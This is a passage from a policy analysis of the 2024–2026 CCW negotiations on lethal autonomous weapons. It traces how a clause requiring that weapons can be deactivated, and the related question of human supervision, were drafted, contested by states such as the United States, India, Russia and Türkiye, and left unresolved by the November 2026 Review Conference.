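The ICRC would ban that munition too, so its supervision clause would never apply to it. The objection matters more for weapons that target vehicles, which both the ICRC and the campaigns would regulate. The Patriot cases show that human supervision can be largely nominal. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 article that sets out the Stop Killer Robots position, warns against treating control as a "box-ticking" exercise.

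Human Rights Watch also cited cluster munitions in answer to the claim that autonomous weapons would be safe away from civilians. Defenders of cluster munitions often said that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. The same could happen with supervision if an army bought a munition because operators could stop it, then later used it under heavy jamming that prevented them from doing so.

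However, the objection applies to any rule that leaves some autonomous weapons legal. A ministry could just as easily defend its munition by pointing to a twenty-minute time limit, which the campaigns support. If a treaty did not require a stop button, the ministry could still buy the weapon, and might buy one without the button.

The campaigns have a better argument when they stress control before activation. A treaty that required only a stop button would ban the torpedo in the empty sea, because it has no communication link, but allow a munition with an excellent link to search a whole city for eight hours. Article 36's rules would probably do the opposite, which seems much safer for civilians. Limits set before launch also still apply if an enemy jams the link.

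Control before activation becomes less useful as time passes. Human Rights Watch said that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. In 2016, Article 36 had given much the same reason for timely intervention, and it still seems a good reason to put the requirement in a treaty.

### The case for something that can be tested

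Critics of "meaningful human control" say it is too vague to be a rule. Article 36 replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until somebody defined it. That point is fair and applies equally to the ICRC's "effective" supervision. But a definition was slow to arrive. In 2017 Article 36 called "meaningful human control" a "placeholder" and acknowledged that its questions for reviewers did not draw a clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), ICRAC members Amoroso and Tamburrini were still working out what the requirement should contain. In its 2024 submission, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called the lack of clarity about human control one of the biggest challenges to effective regulation.

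Testing whether an operator can stop a weapon is much simpler than testing whether a commander "sufficiently" understands it, which no comparable test can establish. Engineers can launch the munition on a range, send the command to stop and time the response. To be 95 per cent confident that the command fails less than once in 100 attempts, they would need 299 successful stops in a row, although they could do many of the launches without a live warhead.

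Testing the stop command would still not show that operators can use it in war. Range tests of the M85 bomblet missed the failures that occurred in Lebanon, and a test of the command could leave out jamming, fatigue and an operator with fifty other tracks to watch. The test would measure intervention and deactivation, but not supervision. Its result might also soon be out of date. Article 36 pointed out in 2017 that a software change could fundamentally alter how people control a weapon, and wanted a new review when that happened.

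The campaigns' limits on time and area are as easy to test as a stop requirement, since an inspector can check whether a munition stops searching after twenty minutes. The need for testable rules is therefore a reason to add a stop requirement to the duty to understand the weapon, but not to prefer one to those limits. A treaty could contain all of these. Human Rights Watch also suggested mechanisms to verify compliance, but did not specify what inspectors would check.

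### The campaigns and the ICRC in 2025 and 2026

Once the GGE had a draft, the campaigns mostly commented on other parts of it. In March 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed a clause restricting the weapons to military objectives by nature, but asked for explicit rules on weapons that target people. That September, Roos Boer of the Dutch peace organisation PAX spoke for the coalition in a statement reproduced in PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025). Boer highlighted predictability and the limits on targets, duration, area and scale as elements to keep, and regretted that the draft no longer contained a general ban on using weapons without meaningful human control.

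The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), required that the weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction. Read literally, "or" would let a timer replace the human. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called the list containing this clause important and did not object to the wording. It asked states to restore a deleted requirement that the weapons' effects be predictable and explainable to users. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) urged states to keep everything in the draft that related to meaningful human control. This presumably included the deactivation clause, though the coalition did not mention it.

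By August 2026 the ICRC's priorities looked similar to the campaign groups'. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to keep the draft's measures on human judgement and control, and to add a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the same month, also called for the ban and warned that states risk downplaying the wider importance of meaningful human control. Neither organisation asked for stronger wording on stopping a weapon.

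The ICRC and the campaigns agree on a binding treaty, a ban on targeting people, and limits on where and for how long the remaining weapons operate. They disagree more about what should happen when human control is missing. Stop Killer Robots, Article 36 and Human Rights Watch want an explicit ban on weapons that people cannot use with meaningful control, but their 2024 submissions do not require a stop button for control to count as meaningful. The ICRC wants a human to be able to stop the weapon wherever this is feasible, and accepts an automatic mechanism where it is not.

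## The text negotiated in Geneva from 2024 to 2026

By December 2025, the GGE's rolling text had only one clause about stopping an active weapon. The clause recommended timely deactivation or an automatic mechanism and did not mention supervision. Several governments, including the United States and India, resisted making it compulsory.

### Two years of revisions

The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, compiled the first version in 2024 from states' proposals and the group's earlier work. He later told diplomats that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The campaign group Article 36 wrote in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) that the early draft brought together points many states had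 accepted for some time.

The draft combined bans with regulations, which SIPRI describes as a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons. The second sets limits and requirements for all others, and any rule on supervision or deactivation belongs there.

Reaching Critical Will lists updated versions that the Chair issued in November 2024 and May 2025. According to the ICRC, the May version restricted the weapons' targets to military objectives by nature.

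On the last day of the September 2025 session, 42 states declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations "on the basis of the rolling text", as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported. They endorsed the draft as a starting point, but not necessarily every clause in it.

### The clause of December 2025

In the version of 18 December 2025, the deactivation clause is paragraph 7D of Box III, which contains the bans and limits. In that paragraph, the CCW GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that states "should" ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

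The word "should" makes this a recommendation. Even if states had copied the sentence into a treaty, a government could have complied with the treaty and still bought a weapon that nobody can stop. The paragraph before it was firmer and described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed for compliance with international law. But paragraph 7 listed deactivation among measures for ensuring such control "inter alia" ("among other things"), so a government could claim to have ensured control in some other way. Paragraph 8 required states to take the measures into account when designing, developing and using the weapons, so a defence ministry would have had to consider a stop command but not install one.

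The "and/or" in the rolling text let states choose an off switch, an automatic mechanism or both. Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's gun needs an off switch but hardly needs a self-destruct device, while a torpedo on the seabed may be able to have only a timer. A plain "and" would have required both on each weapon. But the ICRC's 2024 draft accepted an automatic mechanism only for weapons that no human could stop. The rolling text had no such condition, so a manufacturer could leave out a radio link simply because a timer was cheaper.

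The automatic mechanism could also be very weak. Self-deactivation alone would have been enough under paragraph 7D, although mine law treats it only as a back-up. Any one-way munition with a non-rechargeable battery arguably self-deactivates already. The words "in a timely manner" apply only to deactivation. A munition with no radio link and an eight-hour battery could therefore have satisfied the clause, although other parts of the draft recommended limiting how long and over what area such weapons operate.

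The clause did not specify who deactivates the weapon, and it did not mention human supervision or intervention. Under paragraph 7C, just above it, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, but that concerns changes to the weapon's instructions, not a person vetoing a strike.

Elsewhere the December draft recommended training, displays that operators can understand and measures against automation bias, all of which would help a supervisor, but no sentence required anyone to watch the weapon. One could argue that the draft implied some supervision, since a clear display has little purpose if nobody has to look at it, but a government could easily have defended the opposite view.

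### What changed by August 2026

The Chair revised the rolling text again on 5 June 2026. Its elements then went into a draft final report, which UNODA lists as circulated on 7 July. The draft report kept deactivation as one of four measures for human judgement and control. It omitted the December version's limit to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", a term the ICRC understood to mean military objectives by nature.

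In its August working paper, the ICRC asked governments to keep all four measures in their existing detail, because they gave practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people, and to restore the limit to military objectives by nature.

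The ICRC did not ask the GGE to put human deactivation ahead of the automatic mechanisms, as its own draft of 2024 had done. It may have thought reopening the clause was too risky with one week of talks left, since it described the draft as a baseline that states had to preserve. The two additions would also have reduced the damage from an unsupervised weapon, but they would not have helped a crew that saw civilians gather around a tank and had no way to stop the munition.

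Also in August, the Chair circulated suggestions for a compromise on the paragraphs about the human role. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts of the final session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so they are a better guide to each delegation's position than to its exact words. The Chair proposed no change to the deactivation clause, but he did propose changing the text around it:

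- "Human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement", because some delegations found it unclear to put "human" directly before "control".
- People could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL.
- The Chair avoided verbs such as "must" and "should" when introducing the measures.
- The explicit limit on the number of engagements disappeared, since he thought "scale of the operation" covered it.

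Removing the verbs left it unclear whether the measures were obligatory. Egypt objected that the list now had neither a named subject nor a verb of obligation, so states could treat it as a set of options. Türkiye welcomed the new wording because it understood the measures to be examples.

Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC, Ireland and Egypt wanted to restore the limit on engagements, which can give a supervisor time to prevent a second mistaken strike. Czechia replied that a system defending against many incoming threats may need to fire many times in a very short period. That is a good reason not to set one number for every weapon, but the December draft had not set a number. Czechia's argument also doesn't explain why a munition searching for trucks should be able to strike repeatedly without anyone checking the results.

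### Arguments about the off switch

On 1 September 2026, the second day of the final session, the United States questioned whether deactivation is always necessary to comply with the rules on attacks. It preferred a longer list of measures from which each state could choose, because states have different legal obligations and carry them out differently. If other delegations insisted on measures that are always necessary, the United States wanted the text to link these clearly to distinction, proportionality and precautions. The American objection is much stronger for munitions that complete their attack within seconds than for weapons that stay active for hours, and a clause with an exception for very short attacks could have covered both cases.

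India said that it may not always be possible to deactivate or neutralize a weapon, especially in time. It regarded this as a design feature, to be considered along with the weapon's other characteristics. That argument is partly circular, since the ICRC asks for an off switch precisely because designers can decide whether to include one. But India also made the useful suggestion of allowing for redirecting the weapon. An operator who sends a munition into an empty field protects the families in the truck just as well as one who switches it off. Redirection would be a form of human intervention, which the December clause did not mention.

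Italy and Spain wanted to keep the deactivation clause. Italy saw automatic and manual deactivation as additional protection, and Spain stressed that deactivation should be timely. Cuba seems to have proposed adding an effective capacity for human "intervention, correction or deactivation" to the main paragraph on control, although the transcript is garbled at that point. Cuba's addition would have restored two of the three parts of the ICRC's 2021 clause.

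Most of the governments that discussed the status of the measures disagreed over whether all of them should be mandatory. South Korea, Canada and Czechia did not think every measure should apply in every case. France agreed, although in 2022 it and seven other states had proposed that people must be able to deactivate these weapons wherever technically feasible. Ireland, Egypt and Switzerland opposed making the measures optional.

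That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC called the measures a minimum baseline and said they are all required, though how states apply them will vary. It pointed out that the clause concerned what a user can do, so an officer would not have to deactivate every weapon. It also said the measures reflected existing military practice, including with today's autonomous weapons. Even if that is correct, a government might refuse the duty because it wants to be free to change its practice later, for instance by fielding drones that can attack despite jamming.

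### Whether judgement can end at launch

Ireland's proposal came closest to requiring supervision. It would require humans to keep the judgement needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and the capacity to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Ireland argued that a decision made before activation becomes less meaningful the longer the weapon runs, and it wanted to prevent one such decision from replacing human judgement indefinitely. It said that existing practice already met this standard.

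In the earlier example of the truck that changes passengers, this proposal would have required both the commander's judgement at ten o'clock and a way for someone to stop the munition when the families climbed in. It did not expressly require anyone to watch the truck, but a person can hardly judge whether a weapon's effects will be lawful "in the circumstances of their use" without knowing those circumstances.

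Mexico and Panama backed the proposal, and Brazil and Austria thought it improved the balance of the text. Germany liked most of it but wanted to drop the words about the weapon's whole operation, which could imply constant oversight. Those words were the part of the proposal that most clearly applied after launch. Without them, a commander could argue that setting a time limit before launch was enough to act on the judgement.

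Singapore thought the same phrase was impossible to put into practice. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human probably could not intervene meaningfully. A gun crew may be unable to prevent the first bad shot, but it can still switch the gun off afterwards, which is one way of keeping the capacity to act on a judgement. Singapore also argued that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy, but Ireland had explicitly said that its wording did not require constant direct control.

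Constant supervision is different from constant control. A sailor who watches a gun in automatic mode supervises it constantly without controlling individual shots. Participants in the debate often conflated the two, which made supervision harder to defend. Israel objected to "human judgement and control" partly because the phrase could suggest ongoing control. It said that people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation without continuous supervision. Switzerland, which wanted firm rules, accepted that a consensus text would not imply constant direct human supervision. Chile, which had proposed "constant human supervision" with Mexico in 2021, later supported an intermediate standard without constant direct control.

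### Türkiye, Russia and Pakistan

Türkiye said it fully agreed with human control as a policy but denied that customary law requires it. It wanted the text to state that constant direct human control was unnecessary. It also wanted systems to keep enough autonomy to defend themselves, navigate and complete their missions when an enemy disrupts communications. These are among the situations when a supervisor is least able to intervene. If a weapon could change its own parameters, Türkiye would have let a human either approve each change beforehand or authorise the weapon's use afterwards.

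Russia accepted the Chair's August proposal as a basis for discussion but wanted the text to refer only to international humanitarian law, not to international law as a whole. At the preparatory meeting later in September, it called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law and said each state should decide on its forms and methods. Under that position, a Russian commander could treat a timer set before launch as sufficient control.

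Russia also objected to the terms predictability, traceability and explainability, which it found unclear. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms undefined, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. The United States had serious concerns about the paragraph containing these terms and suggested a narrower one, under which states would test how reliable the weapons are.

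Pakistan defended all four of the paragraph's concepts. It argued that people can foresee an attack's effects only if the weapon is predictable, and that their forecast is useful only if the weapon behaves reliably. It added that investigators can establish afterwards who was responsible only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did. Pakistan did not discuss the deactivation clause in this statement, but its argument about predictability also applies there, because an operator who cannot predict the weapon's next strike will not know when to deactivate it.

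Russia's request for definitions was reasonable, because engineers and lawyers use "explainable" in several senses. But "control", which Russia was willing to keep, was no clearer, because the governments using the word disagreed on whether it had to involve a human. The United States argued that the ordinary meaning of control includes automated measures, while Peru said it could not support any wording that let the weapon control itself.

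### The report adopted in September 2026

The Chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained his changes to the other control measures but did not mention deactivation. On the evening of 4 September, with some paragraphs not yet agreed, he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets talks continue past a deadline. The official date of adoption is 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

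AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement among 128 countries before the GGE had published the text. UNODA lists the document as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It remains unconfirmed what its paragraphs on control and human judgement say about deactivation. Human Rights Watch did not mention a clause on deactivation when it summarised the report, and no government at the preparatory meeting listed deactivation among the measures the group had kept or dropped.

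The text changed until the end, so the drafts do not reliably show the adopted wording. An automated United Nations transcript from 4 September records a Turkish statement about a paragraph on autonomous functions within human-approved parameters. A week later, Norway regretted that the final report did not require humans to authorise material changes to those parameters. At least one of the measures listed alongside deactivation therefore seems to have been removed very late.

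Brazil described the remaining measures as a baseline for putting control and human judgement into effect, while Norway said the report listed only some of the relevant measures. The ICRC welcomed the affirmation that people must retain control and judgement in the use of force, but called the report a missed opportunity because it mostly restated general rules and did not give specific guidance to those who develop and use the weapons. Panama also said the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

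Human Rights Watch said Russia, the United States and other states weakened the report by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria said a few delegations had introduced many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version left out references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development.

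Removing design and development from the text would matter even if the deactivation clause survived, because such a rule has to apply to the people who design and buy the weapon. Russia and the United States had both asked the group to delete a paragraph that applied the whole set of elements to design, development and use. Russia thought it duplicated the paragraph on legal reviews. The United States thought it was unclear about what states should do, and worried that asking them merely to take the elements into account would weaken the legal obligations among those elements. The concern about weakening obligations was fair, but the group could have addressed it by separating the obligations from the recommendations.

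Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It also said that the references to control did not require constant direct human control over a weapon, and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument. Russia and the United States both praised the report. They had little reason to block it, because it was not binding and much of its wording was general.

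### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty wanted the Seventh Review Conference to turn the report into a negotiating mandate. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly urged states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. Their appeal repeated the ICRC's request that humans effectively supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. They renewed the call on 25 August 2026, and the ICRC quoted them as saying the conference offered "the clearest path available" to negotiations.

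Support had grown by then. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 CCW parties. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 made up about 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention requires consensus, so a majority could not start negotiations.

At the preparatory meeting, these states argued that more talks of the same kind would add little after a decade of discussion. Austria feared that without common rules, differing national interpretations would undermine international law. New Zealand wanted a treaty because it would set common obligations and strengthen compliance. Norway acknowledged the report's shortcomings but thought states could resolve them during negotiations, with technical experts meeting alongside the diplomats. It pointed out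 that the CCW had worked this way when it negotiated rules on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, arguing that existing law applies fully and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States wanted a multi-year mandate to work out in more detail how existing rules apply. It also wanted smaller groups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology.

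Singapore shared the aim of binding rules but raised a more practical objection. It thought a treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build and use these weapons did not join. A supervision rule that Russia had not accepted would not bind the makers of drones like those in the Zaporizhzhia attack. But waiting for every major power would let any one of them delay the treaty, and a treaty among willing states could at least settle what their own weapons must be able to do.

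The conference closed on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Work will continue until 2028, and states have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding. Løvold reported that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", and named both Russia and the United States as blocking legal rules.

The word "elaborate" suits both sides. Supporters of a treaty can point out that states now have to produce an instrument, whereas the GGE's earlier task was only to formulate elements for one. The United States had itself spoken in September of elaborating an instrument, while asking for further elaboration of existing law. An instrument could be a protocol under which states "shall" ensure that a human can stop the weapon, or a declaration that they "should", and any of the 128 parties can block either one.
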